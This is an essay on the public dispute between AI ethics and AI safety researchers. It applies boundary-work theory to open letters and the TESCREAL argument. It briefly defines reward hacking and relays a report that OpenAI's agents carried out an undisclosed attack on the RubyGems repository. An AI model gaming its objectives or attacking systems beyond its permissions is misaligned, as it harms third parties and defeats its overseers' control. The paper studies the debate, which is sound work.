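# Do critics reject AI risks because of who warns of them? Camp identity and boundary-work in the dispute over AI risk

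## The two camps, the theory of boundary-work and three explanations to compare

Two groups of researchers study how artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm, and for several years they have quarrelled in public about which harms matter. AI ethics deals with the discrimination, surveillance and exploitation that come with systems already in use. AI safety deals with failures of control and with the catastrophes that more capable systems could cause, up to human extinction. Many people fit neither group, or both. Scholars of AI ethics who dismiss the extinction warning as science fiction sometimes take other speculative warnings about AI seriously, and it is not obvious why they treat the two differently.

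A single conversation from May 2024 contains both attitudes. Speaking to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society dismissed the futurist vision that circulates among people who fear runaway AI as "so far out of the bounds of things that we can plan for". Later in the same talk, Metcalf warned that this vision "is the end of humanity", and the philosopher Émile Torres described a project to replace the human species with engineered successors, which is hardly less speculative than a machine that escapes control. The remarks can be partly reconciled, because Metcalf and Torres were talking about what certain influential people want, which anyone can look up in those people's books, whereas the warning about runaway AI concerns what a machine would do. But the warnings also differ in that the one Metcalf endorses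 treats technologists and their philanthropists as the danger, while many of the same people are giving the warning about runaway AI.

### How effective altruism built a research field

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and careers do most good. It began with causes such as malaria nets and deworming, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* recounts, and many of its members now rank AI among the greatest risks. Longtermism, a view popular within the movement, holds that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Together, these ideas give higher priority to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or any other permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, because if the future could be very large, even a small chance of losing it matters a great deal.

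Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could end humanity. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recast this concern as five engineering problems, including reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. AI ethics has its roots in critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, which looks at how social arrangements shape technical work. The difference shows in how each camp would interpret a hiring program that learned from past employees' CVs and marks down women. A safety researcher tends to see a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher sees a company with a history of hiring men and asks whose interests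 the objective served.

These camps are simplified types. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe them mainly to challenge the division. They argue that people in both camps doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously and want regulation, and that many positions on AI risk belong to neither camp.

EA and AI safety are closely tied. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines four sites where the AI safety community recruits members and produces knowledge, often in the same activity: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. It sketches a typical path in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job at a company that builds language models, and spends spare hours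 reading safety papers on the community's forums.

Money sped this up. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed through his exchange FTX, paid for research, media projects and organisations. Shazeda Ahmed, the study's lead author, told Hendrix that some computer science professors used its grants to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and thought of the money as just a grant from somewhere. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead offered $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that bore on the fund's basic assumptions about AI. After FTX went bankrupt, Beckstead, who had resigned, advised contestants to save their entries for a similar contest at Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned funder of AI safety work.

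Open Philanthropy was already paying for training. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) lists $1.84 million for one year's class of fellows. The sums have since grown. The funder renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In *The Case for AI Safety Capacity-Building Work*, Asya, who works there, puts the grants of its recruitment and training team at over $150 million for 2025. Recipients include university groups, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, and MATS, which pairs beginners with research mentors. In 2023 the team surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them, without prompts, for the top four influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation the team was funding, and a quarter named a university group.

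The 60 per cent figure can't be generalised to all safety researchers, because the funder chose the respondents and wanted to know whether its own grants had worked. Ahmed and colleagues also did not study the ethics camp in any depth, so their work doesn't show how tightly knit that camp is by comparison. But Ahmed, who criticises this community, and Asya, who wants more people to help build it, describe much the same funding and institutions. Critics are right that EA money and EA institutions built much of AI safety.

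Whether that should count against a warning is a separate question. Source discounting, or giving a claim less weight because its source has an interest in it, is often sensible. Ahmed told Hendrix that the philosopher Molly Crockett had asked whether this community has a habit of disclosure, since research funded by the tobacco industry comes with disclosures. Ahmed answered that the community tended to do the opposite, and that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people to play down their links with EA. This gives readers a reason to check such work more carefully. That reason does not apply to a speaker who has no such link, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe the idea that all safety researchers are committed longtermists as an oversimplification.

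### Boundary-work

When researchers tell the public that a rival group is not doing real science, sociologists call it boundary-work. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, noted that philosophers had long looked for the property that separates science from other intellectual activities and had not found one that held up. People still draw the line in practice, as when schools teach chemistry and leave out alchemy, so Gieryn asked how scientists draw it and what they gain. He defined boundary-work as attributing selected characteristics to science (its methods, practitioners, values and so on) in order to construct a social boundary that leaves some other activity outside as "non-science".

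He found three occasions on which scientists are likely to do this. The first is expansion, when a profession wants authority over an area that another profession controls. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall presented science as practical and factual when competing with the Church, but as theoretical and pure when competing with engineers. The second is monopolization, when members of a field exclude rivals who also claim to belong to it by labeling them "pseudo" or "amateur". The third is the protection of autonomy, when members of a field try to prevent outside control by placing the blame for bad consequences elsewhere. For example, in 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences argued that open scientific communication accounted for very little of the technology leaking to the Soviet Union, and that university research should mostly stay free of new restrictions.

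Gieryn's example of monopolization is the quarrel over phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, which resembles the AI dispute in some detail. Phrenologists held that every mental faculty has its own organ in the brain, that the organ's size measures the faculty, and that the bumps on a person's skull therefore reveal their character. Their chief advocate in the city, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. His opponents, among them the anatomists of the medical school, said that his religious and political ambitions had spoiled his judgement and that his theory was too vague to test. When the philosopher William Hamilton checked the claim that the cerebellum is larger in men than in women, and found the reverse, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science and not an exact one. His opponents also objected that he appealed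 to the public over the heads of experts. Combe answered that the experts had already announced their contempt and could not judge him fairly. He lost the quarrel and failed to get a university chair, phrenologists could not use the lecture halls of the School of Arts, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science did not include a phrenological section.

Combe's opponents attacked both his motives and the content of his theory. Gieryn points out that they also had interests to protect, namely their reputations, their division of labour with the moral philosophers, and their peace with the Church. But phrenology was still wrong, because one cannot read a person's character from their skull, however much the anatomists stood to gain by saying so. Some of what they rejected did have value, since physiological psychology later took over some ideas from phrenology's founder, Franz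 Joseph Gall. The concept of boundary-work describes how people draw a line and what they gain from it, but it cannot establish whether the line is in the right place. Gieryn himself refused to accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the panel of bad faith.

He also expected specialties within science to argue this way, so it is reasonable to look for the same style of argument in AI. Expansion appears in the dispute over the word "safety". *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose idea of a safe system includes one that does not discriminate, with California's bill SB 1047, which aimed to prevent mass casualties and major financial damage. A camp that gets its own meaning of the word into law gains authority over issues the other camp claims. The camps can contest the word "existential" in the same way. At the British summit on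 AI safety in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it is not existential for a woman when her abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs.

Monopolization is easier to find, and both camps practise it. On the philosophy podcast Overthink, in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed spoke of university institutions making room for work that "many researchers contest as pseudo scientific and fear mongering". Ethics research is dismissed too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that it has been called "non-technical", and Bristow and colleagues cite people who wrote off its concerns as "pet issues". Safety researchers also draw the line less openly. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the idea that AI safety includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would take in most of AI ethics, and argue that safety researchers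 and organisations talk about their field in ways that do not fit this definition. Again, there can be a real argument behind the dismissive label. Roytburg and Miller argue from an engineer's point of view that a call for justice or inclusivity may be right and still leave the person who trains the model with no idea what to change.

The AI companies offer the closest match to the protection of autonomy. In Transformer's account of "safety-washing", company leaders warn that the systems they are building could be catastrophic, then say they have to build them quickly, before less scrupulous people do. They thus attribute the danger to others and continue their own work.

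### Three explanations and what would tell them apart

In his later book *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn examined more such episodes, including cold fusion and organic farming, and found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from non-science. Nobody can therefore settle the AI dispute by checking the extinction warning against a fixed definition of science. It is more useful to ask why critics move the boundary, and there are three possible answers.

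According to the source explanation, critics reject a risk claim because of who makes it or who pays for it. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, described this attitude to Transformer when she compared academics' old wariness of the safety community to wariness of someone trying to "recruit you to their religion". People can feel this way without knowing the community's arguments. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru trace the race to build human-level AI to a group of futurist ideologies they call TESCREAL, and their argument fits the source explanation at least partly.

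According to the content explanation, critics reject a claim about AI risk because of its mechanism, its evidence or the remedy it recommends. For example, *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) reviews the tacit assumptions behind existential AI risk and concludes that attention should move from the worst imaginable outcome to the ways institutions embed AI now. The complaint that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from present harms is also about content, since it concerns the remedy.

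On the selection explanation, people join a camp because of what they already believe, or because of what their training taught them to count as evidence. Camp and rejection therefore go together without one causing the other, and neither the speaker nor the claim decides the matter at the moment of judgement. A fair amount of evidence supports this. Ahmed told Overthink that recruits to AI safety came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics and physics, with some philosophers. Bristow and colleagues find broadly utilitarian values in the safety camp's research agenda and a priority for people who are worst off in the ethics camp's. But the life stories that Asya collected point both ways. One researcher had decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, before he knew that anybody worked on the problem, which fits selection well. The founder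 of the testing group Apollo started down his path after someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, which looks more like a community shaping its members' beliefs.

Each explanation predicts something that the other two do not. If the source explanation holds, critics should change their verdict when a different person makes the same claim, such as a physicist with no tie to EA. If the content explanation holds, they should change it when the same person fixes the fault they named in the claim. The selection explanation is harder to test. It predicts that new evidence will divide people by their training, whoever reports it, because they disagree about whether it counts as evidence.

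| What changes | Source explanation | Content explanation | Selection explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new speaker makes the same claim | Critics soften | Critics hold their view | Critics hold their view |
| The same speaker repairs the fault critics named | Critics hold their view | Critics soften | Critics find another fault of the same kind |
| New evidence arrives | Reactions depend on who reports it | Critics of every background move | Reactions divide by training |

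Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. A new speaker seldom makes exactly the same claim, and may know more about the subject or have less to gain, in which case critics are right to be less harsh. What critics say about motives is also a poor guide to why they reject a warning. Bristow and colleagues observe that the camps fundamentally disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is, and that this disagreement affects how far each side believes the other is acting in good faith. Someone who finds a warning absurd will naturally wonder why anyone would issue it, and money is an obvious answer. They will then talk only about the source, even though they rejected the warning because of its content.

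A report from September 2026 illustrates how the last row might work in practice. Willison (2026), a software developer, relayed a finding by Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx that OpenAI's agents had carried out an undisclosed attack in May on RubyGems, the public code repository for the programming language Ruby. A sceptic who judges by source will want to know who the three authors are and who pays them, while one who had asked for a documented incident now has one to examine. A security engineer and a sociologist could both accept everything in the report and still interpret it differently, the engineer as a system escaping its controls and the sociologist as a company failing to supervise its product.

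## Two open letters from the Future of Life Institute, 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has tried since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, has twice collected signatures for a demand to stop some part of AI development. The first letter appeared in March 2023, and four scholars of AI ethics wrote a hostile reply that same month. The second, in October 2025, made a different claim and won over a much wider group. Because FLI organised both letters, comparing the reactions gives a rough idea of how much its name mattered, though several other things changed in between.

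### The 2023 letter and the people behind it

The main demand in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was that all AI laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. Other AI research could go on. The letter also listed policies. Several could have come from an AI ethics paper, including liability for harm that AI causes, a system of audits and certificates, and watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real.

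The institute gave its reasons as questions. Should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, or automate away all the jobs? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation? Propaganda and jobs are common topics in AI ethics, while the other two worries belong to AI safety. The word "extinction" does not appear in the text. The opening sentence refers to the "profound risks" of AI with "human-competitive intelligence", and its footnote lists supporting research alphabetically. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the environmental impact and biases of large language models, comes first, just above Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The institute therefore cited Bender, Gebru and their colleagues for a thesis they reject, since they regard human-competitive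 intelligence in such systems as imaginary.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and with the heads of several AI nonprofits. Everyone else first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. The best-known signatories were Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. Some members of the ethics camp also signed, including Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor of AI and technology ethics at the Sorbonne, and Peter Asaro of The New School in New York.

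However, a signature is weak evidence of what the signatory believes. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with signatories, none of whom was strongly confident that a pause would happen. Few had signed because they agreed with all or even most of the letter, and one doubted that anybody who signed expected a six-month pause. Winfield's signature, for example, doesn't show that he feared nonhuman minds, since he may have signed because he wanted the liability rules.

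Critics emphasized the institute's funding. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor, giving about €3.5 million in 2021. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms in 2018, and a halt to anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have affected OpenAI first. These facts are a fair reason to discount the source somewhat.

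The rest of the funding fits the suspicion less well. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* lists Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, as its largest donor "by far". He made one large unconditional gift in 2021, part of which became an endowment. In 2024 the institute took in $85,000 from individual and new donors, spent about $17 million, and covered the difference from the endowment. It says it takes no money from Big Tech or from companies that want to build human-level AI, and that no donor influences its positions except Jaan Tallinn, who sits on its board. This is the institute's own account, but Buterin's later conduct supports it. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?* reported that he publicly distanced himself from the institute in March 2026 and contrasted its approach with his own. If the largest donor disagrees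 with the institute in public, one can't simply infer its positions from its funding.

### The reply from the Stochastic Parrots authors

On 31 March 2023 the research institute DAIR published the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, by Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as accepting "a number of recommendations in the letter", including watermarking, and noting that they had proposed these themselves in 2021. They were therefore willing to endorse a proposal from the Future of Life Institute, but they objected to the "fearmongering and AI hype" around it, which they thought turned the discussion towards imaginary digital minds.

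Axbom (2023) reproduced the passage in which the authors discussed longtermism. They were not surprised to get such a letter from "a longtermist organization", which they described as broadly aligned with a future of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. None of that is in the letter, where the institute wrote only of a "flourishing future" and a "long AI summer". The authors took the vision from what they knew of the institute and its circle. This is the clearest case in the reply of judging a text by who wrote it. But they used the vision to explain why the institute would write such a letter, and did not argue that the letter was wrong because longtermists wrote it.

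They also argued that the letter's language inflates what automated systems can do and makes them sound like people. In their view, this leads readers to imagine a sentient being behind the text, trust ChatGPT's output too readily, and hold the machine responsible instead of the company that built it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had made the point about anthropomorphic language in 2021, two years before the institute's letter, so they can hardly have invented it to attack the institute.

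They also rejected the idea that society has to adapt to AI. The institute had asked for institutions that could cope with "dramatic economic and political disruptions", and hoped that a pause would give society time to adjust. They answered that nobody has to adjust to what "a few privileged individuals" decide to build, and that the race to larger models is a series of decisions made for profit that people could make differently. The two sides were closer on this point than the tone suggests, because the institute had also written that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders".

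The authors considered the urgent dangers to be the exploitation of workers and mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. On the same day, the Future of Life Institute, in its answers to critics, affirmed its concern about discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and harm to workers. The two lists overlap a great deal, and the parties disagreed over whether anything should be added to them.

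### Sorting the reply's reasons

Sorting the reply's statements by type is one way to check how far it depends on the institute's identity. A statement counts as an objection to the source if it would no longer apply had another organisation published the same letter. It counts as an objection to the content if it disputes the letter's claims, omissions or recommendations, and as an objection to the consequences of the framing if it concerns harm that follows when people hear that framing. Objections to content and to consequences both support the content explanation, but they are worth separating because a warning can be true and still have bad effects.

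The table applies this scheme to twelve statements from the reply: the two sentences of DAIR's summary and the ten statements that Axbom, PC Gamer and Fox Business quoted. "Mixed" means two or more codes fit about equally well.

| Statement, shortened | Code |
|---|---|
| Harms from AI are present and follow from what people and corporations do | Content |
| Regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices | Content |
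| Some recommendations are good, but fearmongering and hype overshadow them and steer debate to imagined minds | Mixed |
| The pressing dangers are exploitation and data theft, synthetic media, and concentrated power | Content |
| Such a letter is no surprise from a longtermist organisation, but the number of professional signatories is dismaying | Source |
| It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasised utopia or apocalypse | Mixed |
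| Language that inflates and humanises systems deceives people into seeing a sentient being | Mixed |
| It lures people into trusting ChatGPT and misattributes agency | Consequences |
| Accountability lies with the builders | Content |
| Nobody has to adjust to the priorities of a few privileged individuals | Mixed |
| We should build machines that work for us | Content |
| The race is not preordained, and the profit motive drives it | Content |

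Six of the objections are to content, one is to the source, one is to consequences, and four are mixed and hard to classify. In the sentence about utopia and apocalypse, the stated objection is to a consequence, distraction, but it depends on an objection to content made only in the word "fantasized". If an AI catastrophe were likely, few people would call attention to it a distraction. The sentence about deceptive language is mixed in the same way, since the language deceives people only if it exaggerates.

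The sentence about hype contains an agreement, a denial ("imagined"), a complaint about the effect on public debate, and, in the word "fearmongering", at least a hint about the letter writers' motives. The sentence about privileged individuals could refer to the heads of AI companies or to the institute's backers, and Musk was both. On the first reading, it disputes a claim about whether technology is inevitable, which is an objection to the letter's content. On the second, it attacks the source.

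Even a coder who favoured the source explanation as much as possible, counting both the hint about motives and the mention of privileged individuals, would find support for it in only three of the twelve statements. Nine contain an objection to content (the sentence about hype contains both kinds). These numbers are rough, because another coder would probably classify one or two statements differently, and journalists, who like a colourful line, chose most of the sample. Counting sentences also doesn't measure what motivated the authors, since one remark about longtermists could express the real reason and the other eleven statements could be justification for it. But the reply contains plenty of objections that would apply to the same letter from anybody else.

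The second half of the longtermism sentence is a small piece of evidence against the source explanation. If that explanation is right, critics should soften when people outside the distrusted circle repeat a claim. Thousands of computing professionals, many with no known tie to longtermism, had just signed the letter, and this dismayed the four authors. The evidence is limited because the professionals had signed the institute's text and had not arrived at the same warning independently.

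### Other critics of the 2023 letter

Speaking for herself, Margaret Mitchell was more willing to discuss interests. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes her view that the letter treats questionable ideas as given and so promotes a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI". Her criticism starts with the letter's content and ends with its source. The same kind of argument could be made against Mitchell, who was chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, an AI firm. She also complained that nobody could tell what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. The institute could fix this problem, and within days it tried to by proposing the total computation in a training run as the measure, though it didn't name a threshold.

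Criticism from Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut is harder to explain by who issued the warning. The institute had cited a paper she co-wrote on how current and near-term AI could be an existential risk factor, so she has no objection to the word "existential". She disputed how AI would create such a risk. According to PC Gamer, she said that AI does not need human-level intelligence to make dangers such as climate change worse.

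*A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, accepted that people need to think about AI's long-term impact, but called a pause a feel-good measure that diverts attention from harder policies, such as taxing AI companies to fund the arts. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell agreed with the call to make today's systems more accurate and transparent, but objected that the letter presented human-competitive AI as an accepted fact. Both criticisms concern the letter's content or its proposed remedy.

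Attacks on the source were common too. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that many experts had pointed to the longtermism of the campaign's supporters, a philosophy that its critics trace to the eugenics movement. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which looks back on this letter and the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement of May 2023, records a complaint that some leading signatories were company executives, who could pause whenever they liked. But it reports that virtually all the critics objected that the letters failed to deal adequately with the current problems of AI, which is a complaint about content, whatever else individual critics had against the people involved.

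Some politicians responded to the same letter differently. In April 2023, while the EU was still working on its AI Act, a group of members of the European Parliament published an open letter in response. They doubted the institute's more alarming claims but still treated its letter as a reason to act on powerful AI. Like the Stochastic Parrots response, which supported watermarking, their letter accepted only the parts they found useful, but it did not denounce the institute. This may be because they were writing law and had no academic field to defend, although one letter from one group of legislators can't establish that.

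### The 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its single sentence of thirty words calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it "safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. A short introduction defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and lists the concerns behind the demand. The list starts with economic obsolescence and disempowerment, continues with the loss of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, and ends with human extinction.

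This is in some ways a more radical document than the first one. It asks for a ban with no end date where the 2023 letter asked for six months, and it names extinction outright. In other ways it avoids the faults that the Stochastic Parrots authors had found:

- The institute no longer asserts that existing systems are "human-competitive" or calls them "digital minds". It refers to what AI companies have declared as their goal, which is easy to verify.
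- The public gets a veto, so the text does not ask society to adapt to whatever the companies build.
- Data theft, synthetic media and the exploitation of workers are still missing.
- The organiser is still the Future of Life Institute.

The signatories were far more varied. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the retired US admiral Mike Mullen, the evangelical leader Walter Kim, Prince Harry and Meghan, and, from opposite ends of American politics, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the broadcaster Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The number of signatures is uncertain. The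 institute had over 65,000 within the month, and the statement's own site later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, but a list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's main site gives 134,015.

None of the heads of the US frontier AI companies signed the 2025 letter, according to the post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, whose author personally offered the text to all of them. Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed the extinction statement of May 2023. So a critic who had dismissed the earlier warnings as the work of AI executives could not dismiss this one for the same reason. The post describes a split in the safety camp between people who want to build superintelligence first, because somebody less careful otherwise will, and people who do not want anyone to race for it.

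People gave a wide range of reasons for signing. Of the eleven signatories outside the institute whom Hardin quotes, only two, Stuart Russell and Mark Beall, mention extinction. Robinson saw promise in AI for human rights and for tackling inequality, but feared that the pursuit of superintelligence threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that AI companies would "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising, a concern closer to the ethics camp's than to Bostrom's. These quotations come from a press release, however, and the institute had every reason to show variety. A scientist who signed, writing in Asia Times, called superintelligence a goal set by "a privileged few" with hundreds of billions of dollars behind them. The Stochastic Parrots authors had used nearly the same phrase against the institute's 2023 letter.

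The changes won over at least one couple. An investor explains in Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* that he and his wife signed after holding off on earlier appeals for a pause. The organiser's name evidently did not stop them in 2025. But they already considered superintelligence one of the great dangers and had helped fund research on it for several years, so they were never the kind of critics this dispute is about.

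The evidence is thinner for AI ethics scholars. The clearest example among the signatories is Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The institute's announcement names none of the four Stochastic Parrots authors as signatories, but this doesn't show that they refused to sign, or why they might have. Even a firm refusal from them would be hard to interpret. The source explanation predicts it, because the organiser had not changed. The content explanation allows it, because the institute had fixed only some of the faults they named and had left out the harms they cared about most. Under the selection explanation, scholars who study deployed systems would see little to examine in a system that nobody has built.

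Two and a half years also passed between the texts. In 2023 a reader could think of superintelligence as one subculture's fantasy, but by 2025 companies were openly spending money to build it, and somebody who changed their mind may have been responding to that. The 2025 text also had a wider coalition of signatories, who are part of the source too. Robinson and Benanti might reassure an ethics scholar who distrusts Silicon Valley, while Bannon might put the same scholar off. Separating these effects would require showing both texts to the same scholars at the same time, with the institute's name on half the copies.

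## Rejecting a risk by tracing its ideology: the TESCREAL argument and AlgorithmWatch's position

Gebru and her co-authors mentioned longtermism in only one sentence of their reply to the 2023 letter. A year later, Gebru and Torres discussed it through most of their paper "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal First Monday. The paper traces the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with general cognitive abilities like a person's, back to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. No other text in the dispute bases its argument so openly on who holds a belief. Gebru had published an earlier version of the argument in WIRED at the end of 2022, writing that effective altruism was steering AI research and fueling a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety.

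### From eugenics to artificial general intelligence

The acronym began as a way to save space. At a public event in 2023, which Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* transcribes, Torres explained that whenever the two of them named an influential person they had to list that person's other allegiances. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement and helped to found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the main effective altruist organisation. The letters stand for seven ideologies:

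- **Transhumanism** holds that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically.
- **Extropianism** was the first organised transhumanist movement, in the early 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism** expects a sufficiently intelligent machine to improve itself until it far surpasses humans.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, adds the colonisation of space and the re-engineering of the universe.
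- **Rationalism** is the community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve how people reason.
- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism** complete the acronym.

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton, after Darwin, and tried to change a population over many generations by getting people with approved traits to have more children and everyone else to have fewer. The second came with genetic engineering, which seemed to make it possible to improve people within one generation. Transhumanism links the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley, who had openly endorsed eugenics, popularised the word in a 1957 essay, and the modern movement formed around the end of the 1980s.

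Jaiswal (2025) summarizes Gebru and Torres's paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* and lists four things they think the seven ideologies share. The ideologies have common roots and overlapping members. They combine promises of paradise with threats of doom. They keep the discriminatory attitudes of the old eugenicists, which Gebru and Torres illustrate with the movement's interest in IQ and its support for Charles Murray, a writer known for scientific racism. They are also very influential because billionaires such as Musk, Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz have funded them.

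Particular people connect the ideologies to AGI. Ben Goertzel, the leading modern Cosmist, gave AGI its name, and Gebru told the 2023 audience that reading his work had convinced her the link to eugenics was direct. Musk and Thiel funded DeepMind, and Musk then helped start OpenAI. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which got hundreds of millions of dollars from Bankman-Fried.

Gebru and Torres conclude that much of what passes for safety research is part of the problem. In their view, the promise of utopia and the warning of extinction both make AGI seem like the most important thing in the world, and make the same people seem like humanity's guardians. A company can then call itself a safety organisation while it sells unsafe products. They also think nobody can make AGI safe, because engineers test a product against its intended use, and a machine meant to do everything has no specific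 use to test against.

### The argument in steps

Written out as premises, the argument looks roughly like this:

1. Eugenicists developed transhumanism.
2. The other six ideologies grew out of transhumanism or share its members, its funders and its picture of the future.
3. People who hold these ideologies started and financed the race to build AGI, and they also spread the warning that AGI could kill everyone.
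4. The old eugenicists' prejudices persist among them, so they undervalue harm to marginalised groups.
5. Talk of a future catastrophe helps AI companies escape responsibility for the harm they do now.
6. Nobody can design adequate safety tests for a system without a defined purpose.
7. Therefore researchers should build well-defined systems instead of AGI, and the extinction warning should not decide what counts as AI safety.

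The advice against building AGI depends only on the premise about testing, so an engineer who had never heard of Galton could accept it. The premise is probably too strong. A tester can check whether a model helps people make a nerve agent without listing everything else the model might do, though a long list of such checks would still leave many uses untested. The testing argument is an objection to content, and it leads to much the same conclusion as the doomers' argument. According to Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, and Torres supports a moratorium that might be permanent.

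The other half of the conclusion, about who defines safety, depends on the history, and the weakest part of that history is the claim that the seven ideologies belong together. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who believes one of them as believing all the rest, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Gebru and Torres allow for this to some extent. Jaiswal quotes them as saying that the ideologies drive the race even though not everyone who wants AGI subscribes to them. Brennan grants that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen disagree completely about whether to slow down, but both assume that the future will soon get very strange and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars.

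But lumping them together can lead to plain mistakes. Bareis and colleagues, who cite the TESCREAL paper, write that the ties between Thiel, Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential risk agenda to the centre of US policymaking. Andreessen thinks people who push to delay AI are responsible for deaths, so it is hard to see how he could have brought that agenda to Washington.

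Gebru also had to explain why some distinguished scientists outside the bundle had begun giving the same warning. She told the 2023 audience that Bengio, whom she had known for a long time, "was not in that bundle", and attributed his change of mind to a conversation with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. She connected Hinton to the bundle through his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. These explanations may be right, but they make the theory very hard to test, because any outsider who comes to agree with the warning is then counted as a convert. Torres recalled that longtermists had tried for years to interest both men in superintelligence and failed. So contact with the ideology can't have been enough to persuade them, and something else must have changed by 2023.

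### What the origin of a belief can show

Gebru has acknowledged her own stake in the dispute. Ten years earlier, most people in AI laughed at this sort of talk and she could avoid it, but by 2023 its believers were behind so much of the funding that she felt they were "preventing me from doing my job". Gieryn expected to find boundary-work in this kind of competition. If a motive were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit everyone's, including hers.

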